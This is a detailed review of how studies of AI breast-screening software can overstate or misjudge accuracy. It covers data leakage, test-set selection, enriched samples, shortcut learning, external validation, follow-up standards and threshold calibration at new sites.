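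An inflation of 0.03 to 0.04 is modest for a collection in which a third of test images may have a copy in the training set. The estimate is uncertain, because scores on the fifths of the cleaned data ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 and removing duplicates left fewer images to train on. Duplicates may also inflate scores less for outlining than for classification. Musah and colleagues noticed that the copies often had different outlines, so memorising one would not give the exact answer for the other, whereas a memorised "benign" or "malignant" label would usually be right.

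Splitting images by patient prevents leakage between training and test sets only if the patient identifiers are correct. Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, set out to prevent leakage in four ultrasound collections. But Wang counted 1,875 patients in the BUS-BRA collection, one for every image, whereas Nizar, Rachmatullah and Supardi (2026), in *CLC-YOLO*, report 1,064. Wang also counted 780 patients in BUSI, which has no patient identifiers. Both collections were therefore probably split by image. The mean AUC was 0.801 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 0.719 when they came from different ones, and leakage may explain part of this gap.

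Leakage can also come from augmentation, which adds rotated or flipped copies of images to give a network more varied training data. If researchers do this before they split the data, a rotated copy of a test image can end up in the training set. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a study in which Zeng and Zhang made this mistake with microscope images of breast tissue. They tripled 60,000 image patches that contained cancer, then split the whole set at random. The system had an F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV) of 86.4% on the contaminated test set and 77.1% on patches from 30 patients they had kept separate.

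Leakage probably didn't cause most of the nine-point drop in F1. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. F1 depends on how common cancer is, and the extra copies had raised the share of cancer patches from 28% in the original data to about half. If the separate patients had roughly the original share, F1 would have dropped by about this much even without leakage. The study is a clear example of a bad method, but it is weak evidence of how much that method inflates results.

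### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers usually try many model designs, settings and thresholds. If they pick the version that does best on the test set, its score is partly luck. Suppose ten systems all have a true sensitivity of 80% and make their errors independently. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average on a test set with 20 cancers, and about 84% on one with 200. Real systems tend to miss the same cancers, which makes the effect smaller, but developers often compare far more than ten versions.

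Samala, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Hazards of data leakage in machine learning*, tested how repeatedly checking a program against the same validation images affects its score. They trained the program to tell malignant from benign masses using mammograms from 1,882 patients. The program chose which image features to use by checking its performance on a validation set of 508 image patches. The team kept another 847 patches out of this process. They had split the data correctly by patient, so any difference between the scores on the two sets would come from the repeated checking. According to Toufah and colleagues, the validation score could greatly overestimate performance on the 847 patches.

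Setting the threshold can introduce the same fault. Developers who have seen the test scores can place the threshold just below the lowest-scoring cancer they want to catch, then report a sensitivity that is unlikely to be matched in new patients. In one of the microwave studies, researchers similarly chose the processing settings using the same 61 breasts for which they reported results.

Nizar and colleagues compared a standard ultrasound network with six modified versions on four image collections. On three of the collections, they used the same images to decide when to stop training and to report the score, and they warn that these scores are optimistic. Only BUS-BRA had a separate test set. However, they chose the winning design from its results on all four collections, so selection had some effect on the BUS-BRA score too.

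Reviews can also introduce bias when they choose which results to include. One study had tested several systems, and Ciurescu and colleagues used the best one (AUC 0.956) in the first version of their meta-analysis. After peer review, they switched to the middle-ranking system (AUC 0.922).

### Too many cancers, or cancers that are too easy

Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes about 140 cancers. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that requires mammograms from about 17,500 women. Most researchers save effort by using an enriched dataset, in which cancers are much more common than in screening. This is a legitimate way to measure sensitivity, but the resulting PPV is useless as a guide to practice.

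The system in the earlier worked example had a PPV of 11% in screening but 94% when half the cases were cancers. It flagged 80% of cancers and 5% of cancer-free cases, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 16 (80% divided by 5%), whatever the starting odds. When half the cases are cancers, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1, while in screening they rise from 1 to 124 to 16 to 124.

| Share of cases with cancer | PPV of the same system |
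|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.8% (screening) | 11% |

Changing only the share of cancers in a test set does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Consistent with this, Ciurescu and colleagues found no sign across 14 studies that AUCs differed between enriched and consecutive samples (p = 0.94). However, 14 studies are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and Ciurescu and colleagues excluded studies that tested a system only on public collections, where selection may be worst.

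A system's measured sensitivity rises when the cancers in the test set are easier to see than those in a clinic. Suppose 70% of the cancers in a screening programme are obvious and the system finds 95% of them, while the other 30% are subtle and it finds 45% of those. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. If it is tested on an archive of past images that contains only the obvious cancers, its sensitivity is 95%. This can happen without dishonest selection, because researchers may drop images that are hard to label, or the hospital may have kept only cases that were useful for teaching.

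A French study, *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), illustrates several kinds of selection. Twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms with and without an AI product, and their average AUC was 0.773 with it and 0.739 without. More than 20% of the cases were cancers, and the study excluded cancers with two separate sites. Among lesions graded "probably benign", 22% were malignant, against about 3% in practice. Radiologists prompted by software to take such lesions more seriously will therefore find many more cancers per false alarm in this study than in a clinic.

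The readers also worked under worse conditions than usual. They had no extra views, and they had earlier mammograms for only 85 of the 314 examinations. Dang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gur and colleagues in which radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than when they read the same examinations in a laboratory. A study that compares software with radiologists in a laboratory may therefore underestimate the radiologists.

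Public image collections differ in whom they include and what they count as a positive case. The details below come from Toufah et al., Al Shafi et al., Nizar et al., and *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton et al., 2026).

| Collection | Contents | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | Scanned film mammograms of 1,566 patients, no normal screening examinations | Pathology |
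| CMMD | Digital mammograms of 1,775 patients, no normal screening examinations | Biopsy |
| INbreast | 410 digital mammograms from 115 cases | Radiologist's grade of suspicion |
| KAU-BCMD | 2,378 mammograms in the public archive | Radiologists' grade of suspicion |
| NLBSD | 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, 149 of them suspicious | Radiologist's suspicion at screening |
| BUSI | 780 ultrasound images of 600 women | Label supplied with the image, with no stated biopsy proof |

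When images are labelled according to a radiologist's opinion, a perfect score means only that the system agrees with the radiologist. Testing on these images cannot show whether the system would find cancers that people miss.

Results can differ widely between these collections. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues describe work by Abdikenov and colleagues, who tested several networks and reached an AUC of 0.905 on INbreast but no more than 0.621 on NLBSD, the only collection in the table drawn from an organised screening programme. The two collections differ in size as well as difficulty, with INbreast far smaller. Still, a developer who had used only INbreast would have had no warning of the much weaker results on NLBSD.

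### Shortcut learning

A system can score well on patients it has never seen by relying on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. This is called shortcut learning. Test images from the same dataset have the same feature, so the score stays high until the system is tested on images from another source.

Toufah and colleagues tested KAU-BCMD for shortcuts by giving a simple program only each image's width, height, number of pixels and ratio of width to height. These should not help distinguish normal from suspicious images, so the AUC should have been about 0.5, the level of chance. It was 1.000 in their own copy of the collection and averaged 0.979 in the public archive. No image in the normal group had the same dimensions as any image in the suspicious group, probably because someone had exported or cropped the two groups separately.

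Most developers shrink all images to one size before training, which removes image size as a clue but leaves traces of it. After Toufah and colleagues resized the images in the public archive, four simple statistics on sharpness and contrast still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.847. They did not measure how much an ordinary network gains from these clues, so it is not known how much published results on KAU-BCMD are inflated. All three researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent in this area, but the files are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

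Other collections have weaker clues. In CMMD, 51% of breasts in the first part and 98% in the second have cancer, so knowing only which part an image came from gives an AUC of 0.775. In CBIS-DDSM, image size predicted cancer with an average AUC of 0.654 over repeated splits. That is above the limit of 0.60 that the team had set, but they decided to judge by the average after seeing the results. On the official splits, the mass and calcification parts were each below the limit. Larger images in this collection may also show larger breasts.

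Sonographers place visible measurement marks on a lesion to record its size. In BUSI, Pawłowska and colleagues found these marks on 127 of the 647 images with a lesion and on none of the 133 normal ones. A network that learned to detect the marks would appear to be detecting lesions.

Shortcuts can also appear when researchers combine image collections, and Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues believe they found a case. They took a network already trained on other mammograms, left it unchanged, and trained only a final layer to separate suspicious from normal examinations in NLBSD. They then retrained that layer with extra positive cases from CMMD, CBIS-DDSM or both, and tested every version on the same NLBSD examinations with the same threshold.

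| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLBSD only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With CMMD positives | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Adding examples of disease from other collections had made the system worse at finding suspicious examinations. To explain this, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained the final layer to identify which collection an image came from, and it did so almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). In the mixed training sets, every outside image was positive and every normal image came from NLBSD. They conclude that the added images pushed the system towards recognising the source instead of the disease.

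They also tested the retrained versions on mixed sets, in which the normal examinations came from NLBSD and the positive ones came from both NLBSD and the outside collections. These results offer a way to check whether the versions relied on the source of an image. A system that did so would score nearly all the outside images higher than the normal ones, so its AUC for the outside images would be close to 1. The AUC for the whole mixed set is the average of the AUCs for the two groups of positives, weighted by their numbers. If outside images made up even half of the positives, relying on the source should have given the version trained with CMMD an AUC of about 0.82. Its AUC was 0.653, and the other two versions had AUCs of 0.651 and 0.648.

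The shortcut explanation fits the CMMD result only if outside images made up less than 3% of the positives. That is implausible, because a fifth of NLBSD contains only about 30 suspicious examinations, while CMMD has 1,775 patients. So although the source of an image is easy to detect, the trained systems do not seem to have relied on it much. This is surprising, because in training an image's source was almost enough to identify its label. The team used early stopping, which kept the version with the best validation score, and that version may not yet have learned the shortcut.

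The drop may also be due to differences in labeling. The positives in NLBSD are examinations that a radiologist found suspicious, and most women recalled from screening do not have cancer. The outside cases are lesions that were biopsied, many of them easy to see. Training on these may teach a system little about the faint signs that lead to recall. The study did not count cancers in NLBSD, so the fall in sensitivity does not show that the system missed more of them.

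The reported p-values may also understate the role of chance. With about 30 suspicious examinations in the test set, a drop from 0.66 to 0.53 amounts to about four examinations. The team counted the four images in each examination separately, which they acknowledge makes the p-values too low. In the extreme case, where four images of a woman carry no more information than one, the standard errors would double and at least two of the three drops in AUC would no longer be significant.

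Even so, adding images of cancers from outside sources did not help, and developers should not assume that it will. To find out whether a shortcut was responsible, researchers could also add normal images from those sources, so that the source no longer predicts the label. A similar approach has worked in hip fracture research. Toufah and colleagues describe a network that seemed to predict fractures from X-rays. Its predictions fell to chance when researchers tested it on a group in which fracture risk no longer varied with patient and hospital factors.

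### The 2021 review, and what small studies can do

These faults affected the early studies reviewed by Freeman, Geppert and colleagues in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (*BMJ*, 2021). Five small studies, with 1,086 women in total, all found AI more accurate than a single radiologist. Nearly half of those women had cancer, and the radiologists read the images in a laboratory. Three larger studies, with 79,910 women, compared AI with the original decisions radiologists made in the clinic. They found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together.

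The two groups of studies differed in more than size. Laboratory reading puts radiologists at a disadvantage, while comparing AI with their original decisions favours them, because those decisions determined which women had a biopsy. The 36 systems also came from only three studies, so they don't provide 36 independent results. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it covers systems from 2021 or earlier, but it showed that the choice of cases and comparison could reverse whether AI or radiologists appeared to perform better.

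A small study can still show that a system misses too many cancers. If a system finds only 10 of 20 cancers, the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is about 73%, so a claim of 90% sensitivity for similar patients is very unlikely to be true. Small studies are also an inexpensive way to check that the software can read a hospital's image files and to estimate how many cancers a larger study will need.

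Small image sets also allow researchers to examine every error. Dang and colleagues describe a cancer that the software and all 12 radiologists missed on ordinary mammograms. It was visible only on tomosynthesis, which the readers did not have. An average over thousands of women would have hidden this case, which suggests that software may never learn to detect some cancers from ordinary mammograms, even with more training.

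## Testing the system on other hospitals' patients

External validation avoids several faults that inflate results on small image collections. The same woman's images are very unlikely to be in both the training and test data, and a system that has learned to recognise one hospital's way of exporting files gains nothing from it elsewhere. But researchers use "external" for tests of very different quality. *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 external validations, which ranged in size from 51 to 275,900 mammograms.

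### What makes a validation independent

The most convincing validations use patients from hospitals that supplied no data for developing the system. They include every woman who attended over some period, or a random sample of them, so that nobody can leave out the difficult cases. The developers fix the software version and decision threshold before the test, and people with no stake in the outcome analyse the results. Researchers then follow the women long enough to learn about cancers that everyone missed at first.

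Testing a system on other hospitals' patients takes a lot of work, as the UK pilot by Cushnan and colleagues shows. Public Health England and NHSX, the NHS's technology unit at the time, set up the pilot with hospital researchers. The team selected 26,000 women to match everyone who attended two centres in southern England in 2013–2015. To measure sensitivity for different grades of cancer, they assembled a second set of 2,052 examinations, all from women who had cancer at the time or developed it later.

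The image database records which images companies have received, so the team could prevent leakage by excluding every woman whose images the vendor already had. But the vendor had received other women's images from the same database and the same two centres, so the system was not necessarily tested on new sites. Google's NHS study has the same weakness, because two of its five screening services had already supplied images for training or tuning.

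The pilot tested the software at two thresholds. The team chose the first to match the average second reader's specificity, and at that threshold the software recalled women at the same rate as the second readers. At the threshold the vendor recommended for clinics, it found significantly more cancers but raised more false alarms. Cushnan and colleagues recommend testing both the vendor's threshold, which clinics would use, and a standard one, which allows a fair comparison with people and other products. They did not publish the product's name or its accuracy, so the pilot is useful only for its methods.

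Even when the software recalled as many women as the second reader, it disagreed with the first reader more often than the second reader did. It missed some cancers that people had found and flagged others that people had missed. A service that used it would have to send more cases to arbitration, which takes much longer per case than ordinary reading.

Cushnan and colleagues also advise against removing examinations from a test set to suit the product. They say evaluators should include examinations that the software may reject, count the rejections and check that the error messages are clear. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial product, Transpara, on all the women who had their first screen at a Melbourne service in 2017. The company did not lead the study. The software could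 not score 296 of the 7,829 examinations, including those of three women whose cancers were found at that screen. It gave its highest score to 63 of the other 67 women with cancer, or 94%. Counting the three unscored cancers as missed lowers the figure to 90%.

Evaluators must also decide in advance how much worse than a human reader the software can be and still pass. A system is "non-inferior" if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a shortfall larger than this margin. Such studies have traditionally allowed 10 percentage points. Cushnan and colleagues chose 5 and thought even this might be too generous. Five percent of the 19,291 cancers the English programme found in 2024/25 is nearly 1,000 cancers a year, although the other reader would catch many of them. A smaller margin requires a larger study. With 470 cancers, the pilot had an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority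 at 5 points and a 90% chance at 10.

### How follow-up changes the score

In the retrospective part of Google's study, Kelly and colleagues tested the company's system on women screened at five NHS services, mostly in 2015 and 2016. Google employees ran the study with NHS and university researchers. The team selected 25,000 women from each service and analysed 115,973 after exclusions. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months and divided the cancers into three groups. The numbers flagged below are calculated from the published percentages.

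| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen itself | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screen | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

The system's sensitivity was 91.3% for the 876 cancers that the programme found at the original screen, and 54.1% when the 1,125 cancers it did not find at the time are included. Both figures are based on the same flags on the same images. No reader could have seen all of the additional cancers. Across all 2,001 cancers, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the whole programme's, with two readers and arbitration, was 44%.

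The lower figure is better for comparing software with people. If only screen-detected cancers count, human double reading finds 100% of them by definition, so software can at best match it. Any cancer that the software flags but every reader missed then counts as a false alarm.

Changing the standard can even reverse the ranking. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested a system called Mia on 275,900 examinations from England and Hungary. They report how many cancers of each kind the software and the first reader flagged, so sensitivity can be calculated in three ways.

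| Cancers counted | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| Plus interval cancers | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Plus cancers found at the next screen | 70.2% | 65.0% |

The first reader did better by the first standard, and the software did better by the other two. The table also shows that most of the difference between Mia's 70% and the Google system's 54% comes from the mix of cancers each study counted. Sharma and colleagues had incomplete follow-up for many women, so they knew of fewer cancers found later. If the Google system had been tested on their mix of cancers and had kept its own detection rate for each kind, its sensitivity would have been about 71%. Sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if both counted the same kinds of cancer in similar proportions.

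For the same reason, evaluators need a realistic mix of cancers. Too many interval and next-round cancers make the software look better relative to the readers, and too many screen-detected ones do the opposite. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases were missing some interval cancers, so they added randomly chosen ones until each service's data matched its official interval cancer rate. They also replaced most women who had no follow-up screen with similar women who did. This replacement makes the "no cancer" labels more reliable but leaves out women who stopped attending, who may differ from the rest.

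Some researchers count only the later cancers that were visible in hindsight. In the Melbourne study, three radiologists re-examined the original mammograms and excluded invasive cancers that had left no sign. Of the 67 invasive cancers that remained, the software found 59 (88%) and the radiologists 54 (81%). Of all 82 later invasive cancers, the software found 60 (73%) and the radiologists 54 (66%). These differences of five and six cancers could easily be due to chance.

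A flag on a woman who later develops cancer may also be a coincidence, since the Google system flagged 5.7% of women who stayed free of cancer. Of the interval cancers it flagged, it had marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact lesion in 58%. An unrelated mark lands in the correct breast about half the time, so if 12% were in the wrong breast, roughly another 12% were probably in the right one by chance. That would make about a quarter of the flags coincidences, and the lesion figure suggests there may have been more. The system still seems to have detected early signs of many interval cancers, but fewer than 25% of them.

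Overall, the system flagged about 208 more women with current or future cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more women with neither. It did best at first screens, where it would have recalled 7.1% of women, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and found at least as many cancers. At later screens it would have recalled more women than the human readers did, probably because it uses only the four current images, while people also compare them with images from earlier screens.

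### What happens after a disagreement

Both studies also simulated replacing the second reader with software, but they treated arbitration in opposite ways. Kelly and colleagues counted a cancer as detected if it would have reached arbitration or assessment, without knowing whether an arbitrator would have dismissed it. On that basis, the human and AI pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but failed to find 40 that two humans had detected. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitration reads rose by 60%.

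Sharma and colleagues instead reused the decisions that people had made at the time. If the software flagged a cancer that both readers had missed, the simulation usually used the second reader's decision, so the cancer still counted as missed. The software flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 of them counted as detected under this method. Sensitivity at the English centres fell from 86.1% with two human readers to 83.9% in the simulation, while the recall rate stayed at 3.8%.

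The first method probably overstates the benefit and the second probably understates it. The benefit in practice depends on how often an arbitrator accepts the software's finding of a cancer that two colleagues missed, and researchers cannot measure that from old images alone.

### What an average predicts for a new hospital

Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of AI reading on its own, covering about 1.2 million examinations. The pooled AUC was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.731 to 0.960.

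The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average across studies. The prediction interval is the range in which the result of one new study would be expected to fall. Measuring thousands of women would give their average height to within a few millimetres, but the next woman measured could still be much taller or shorter. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know how well it might work on its own patients, so the prediction interval is more relevant.

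More studies would narrow the confidence interval but would hardly change the prediction interval. Ciurescu and colleagues did the calculation on the logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC), which keeps the resulting AUCs between 0 and 1. On that scale, the true results of different studies have a standard deviation of about 0.48, while the standard error of the average is only about 0.13. With an unlimited number of studies, the confidence interval would shrink to a point, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.76 to 0.95.

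The 14 studies tested different products, used different follow-up periods and covered different kinds of patients. These differences all widen the prediction interval, so it is not a forecast for one particular product. The performance of a product that has already done well at several similar hospitals should vary less. For an unfamiliar product that has not been tested locally, 0.731 to 0.960 is a reasonable guide to how far its performance could be from the average.

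Ciurescu and colleagues found no sign that accuracy had improved between 2019 and 2025, so year of publication could not explain the spread in results. Results differed most by region, with a pooled AUC of 0.928 in Europe, 0.906 in North America and 0.840 elsewhere. But three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data, so the difference could come from the systems, the patients or how closely the patients matched the development data.

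Only three of the 14 studies also reported an AUC for radiologists. The software did better in two of them (0.840 against 0.814, and 0.800 against 0.740) and much worse in the third, a large Australian study by Marinovich and colleagues (0.830 against 0.930). An AUC of 0.83 or 0.84 can be better or worse than that of radiologists, depending on the cases and on how researchers measured the radiologists' performance.

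### Two competitions and a benchmark

Public competitions separate developers from test data more strictly. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large one in mammography, the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016–2017, which the research organisation Sage Bionetworks hosted. The 126 teams never saw the competition's images. They submitted their software, and the organisers ran it behind a firewall, first on examinations from a health provider in Washington State and then on 166,578 examinations from Stockholm that no team had trained on.

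The top 20 methods ranked almost identically in the two countries, with a correlation of 0.98 between their AUCs. But the best method's AUC was higher in Sweden (0.903) than in the United States (0.858). Schaffter and colleagues suspect that the Swedish cancers were easier to detect because the women went longer between screens. A test at one hospital may therefore show which system is better without accurately predicting how well it will do elsewhere.

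No single method matched the American radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best method had a specificity of 66.3%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Combining eight methods with the radiologist's decision raised specificity to 92.0%. In Sweden, a similar combination improved on a single reader but not on the consensus of two readers. The study followed women for only 12 months, although many Swedish women went about two years between screens, so it missed some interval cancers.

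The Radiological Society of North America held a second competition in 2023. Researchers led from the University of Nottingham later tested 1,537 of the entries on 10,830 single-breast examinations. According to RSNA (2025), the median sensitivity was only 27.6%, with a specificity of 98.7%. Sensitivity was low largely because entrants had tuned their thresholds to avoid false alarms. Combining the ten best entries raised it to 67.8%, since different algorithms found different cancers. Performance also varied significantly by clinical site and make of machine.

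Both competitions are now out of date as a guide to what software can do. A more recent test covers foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), mainly from VinUniversity in Hanoi and Imperial College London, compared 15 of them in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer to recognise cancer. For this they used an Australian set of 234 examinations with cancer and 5,861 without, holding back about a fifth for testing. They then tested the models on public collections from other places.

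The best model, MaMA, had an average AUC of 0.718 on the outside collections. Its results, like those of the other leading models, varied widely between collections. Training on mammograms did not always help. DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs, reached 0.677 but fell to 0.626 after further training on mammograms from one American collection.

These figures are weak evidence about commercial products, whose developers train the whole network for the task. They also do not show that models identify cancer less accurately on outside collections, where the average score for cancer was slightly higher than on the Australian test images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the collections define cancer and how difficult their cases are. AUCs fell by an average of 0.09 on two tasks with more consistent labels, grading breast density and grading suspicion. The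 benchmark is a good reason not to assume that a large model, or one trained on many mammograms, will work in a new hospital.

### A system that carried over

The study of Mia is some of the best evidence that a finished product can work in several places. It covered seven sites in two countries and machines from four manufacturers. Kheiron Medical Technologies, Mia's developer, ran the study and several of its employees co-wrote the paper, but an outside research company wrote and carried out the main statistical plan. The developers fixed the software version and thresholds beforehand. Sharma and colleagues state that no woman in the study had contributed data to the software's development, but they do not rule out that the same sites had supplied data from other women.

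At the three English centres, each using a different make of machine, Mia alone had a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% and a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9%. The centres' populations also differed, so the effects of machine and population could have cancelled out, but they are unlikely to have done so at all three. In Hungary, sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity 96.1%. The higher sensitivity may be partly due to the shorter follow-up there, which was two years instead of three.

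Consistent results can still be poor. Mia flagged 10% to 11% of cancer-free women in England, while the first readers flagged 3% to 5%. In the simulation, arbitration kept the recall rate level, but the share of cases needing it rose from 3.3% to 12.3% across all sites. The study's non-inferiority margin was also loose. It allowed each measure to be up to 10% worse in relative terms, so a fall in sensitivity from 86% to 78% would have been within the margin.

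### What averages hide

Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations and looked for four kinds of error: missed cancers, false alarms, marks in the wrong place on images from women who had cancer, and failures to process the images. Nearly all the studies reported only the first two. One examined wrongly placed marks, and one reported having no processing failures.

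The review gives errors as a share of all examinations, which makes missed cancers look rare. In a Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues, Transpara missed 212 cancers in 122,969 examinations when the threshold was a score of 9. That is 0.17% of examinations but 22% of the 957 cancers. The radiologists had also missed 113 of these, which were interval cancers, but had found the other 99.

The types of cancer the software misses matter as much as the number. In a Swedish study in the same review, the software gave low scores to seven cancers. All were invasive, and six were spiky-edged masses in dense breasts. In Melbourne, both radiologists recalled a woman who had an enlarged lymph node in her armpit and a fast-growing 29 mm cancer partly hidden by dense tissue. The software gave her 7 out of 10, below the threshold. Waugh and colleagues suggest that it did not recognise the significance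 of the lymph node. In the 2023 competition, the ten best algorithms all missed the same 6 mm invasive cancer, so a second AI system will not always catch what the first one misses.

Breast density is the most obvious subgroup to check, but only 7 of the 26 studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed reported results by density. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compared software with radiologists and found that both had a sensitivity of 77.8% in non-dense breasts. In the second-densest standard category, the radiologists found 25 of 33 cancers (75.8%) and the software found 21 (63.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists also recalled 22.2% of the women in this group, compared with 6.5% for the software. With a lower recall threshold, the software might have found as many cancers, so the comparison does not establish that it is worse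 at reading dense breasts.

Evidence on whether AI's accuracy varies with age is mixed. Castelo Branco and colleagues, citing a single study, report that AI was less accurate in women under 50. In the DREAM competition, adding AI to a radiologist's decision improved specificity in most groups but not in the oldest women. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences by age, and the software performed particularly well compared with the first reader in women over 65. These studies tested different systems, so a service would need results by age for the product it plans to use.

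Most studies are too small to show whether the software works equally well across ethnic groups. Kelly and colleagues included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, 21 of whom had cancer. The software failed the non-inferiority test in this group because its sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. It also failed in the most deprived tenth of areas, where it found more cancers than the first reader, because the confidence interval was so wide. These results are not evidence of harm, but they do not show that the software is safe for these women.

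Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. These figures do not match. Their own data had fewer than 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, so that many examinations would yield about 75 to 115, or 170 to 260 including cancers found later. Even 10,000 examinations is out of reach for small groups. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 1% of their study, so a study with the same make-up would need around a million women to include 10,000 of them.

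The practical alternative is to collect extra cases from small groups, as Cushnan and colleagues recommend. This is hard to do. Only 38 of the 2,052 examinations in their own set, which came from women with current or later cancer, were from Black women. Poor records make it harder. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a UK study of software that estimates future risk, had ethnicity data for fewer than 30% of the women.

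Averages can also hide differences between machines, even those from the same manufacturer. In the retrospective study, the Google system would have recalled 6.5% of women overall. The rate was 6.3% for women imaged on an older Hologic model, who made up most of the data, and 10.9% for those imaged on a newer one. Only 4,692 women had been imaged on the newer model, too few to change the average much, but a hospital that had just switched to it would have seen the higher rate.

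## Setting the decision threshold at a new site

At a new hospital, an AI system can rank women in nearly the right order and still flag far too many or far too few. Suppose a new X-ray machine makes slightly sharper images, and every score rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The AUC does not change, because each woman with cancer still outranks the same healthy women. But the system now flags many healthy women who used to score just under the threshold.

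The same can happen when a manufacturer updates the machine's software, or when the women who attend are younger or have denser breasts than those whose images the vendor used to set the threshold. A screening service therefore has to set the threshold, or at least check it, on its own images.

### What happened in Aberdeen

Before de Vries and colleagues evaluated Mia live in Aberdeen, researchers there tested an earlier version of the product on 55,916 past examinations from the local screening service. The images came from five machines of the same Hologic model. Mia's developers had trained it on Hologic images, but nobody had yet evaluated it on this model. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening. But at the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data, compared with the 5.0%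 that the service had recalled.

The researchers gave the vendor a sample of local examinations with known outcomes, which the vendor used to set new thresholds. On the examinations kept back for testing, the new thresholds reduced the AI's recall rate to 13.0%, but also reduced the number of cancers it flagged from 298 to 277 out of 303. The old threshold had produced about 760 additional false alarms for each of the 21 extra cancers it flagged.

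After calibration, Mia's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 86.1% for the first human reader, a difference that could be due to chance. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, who flagged 5.4%. At that rate it could be used alongside a human reader, with arbitration to remove false alarms, but not to decide recalls alone.

The vendor first tried a single threshold for the whole site, but with it the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The jump came on a different date for each of four machines, each time coinciding with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI itself and the first reader's recall rate had changed little, if at all, so the upgrade is almost certainly the cause. The vendor eventually set one threshold for the old software (0.27) and another for the new (0.43). Human readers were about as accurate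 after the upgrade as before it, so their work would not have revealed the problem.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

A service introducing an AI reader can follow a similar sequence. It runs the software on its own past examinations, sets a threshold for each type of machine and software version, and checks the thresholds on examinations it did not use to set them. It then runs the software silently on live cases, compares the AI's recall rate with the human readers', and adjusts the thresholds if necessary. It repeats the sequence after any change of equipment.

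The first step, choosing a threshold from past cases, takes many images. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that Google used 10,000 past cases from each of two London centres to do this, and planned to do the same before launching at any other NHS centre. At the cancer rate in English screening, 10,000 examinations include only 80 or 90 cancers.

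A service can save computing time by processing the examinations of all women with cancer but only some healthy women. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested this on a year of Swedish screening. They used 867 examinations from women with cancer and 4,334 from healthy women, and gave the healthy women's examinations extra weight to restore their natural share. The results were statistically similar to those from all of that year's examinations, roughly 41,000.

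The service also has to decide what the threshold should achieve, such as matching the specificity of human readers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a test in which the software matched human specificity at a threshold of 4.5, although the developer recommended 10. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 4.5 raised the software's sensitivity, counted by breast, from 88.7% to 92.1%, compared with 87.5% for the average reader. So a vendor's threshold can be stricter than necessary, the opposite of what happened in Aberdeen.

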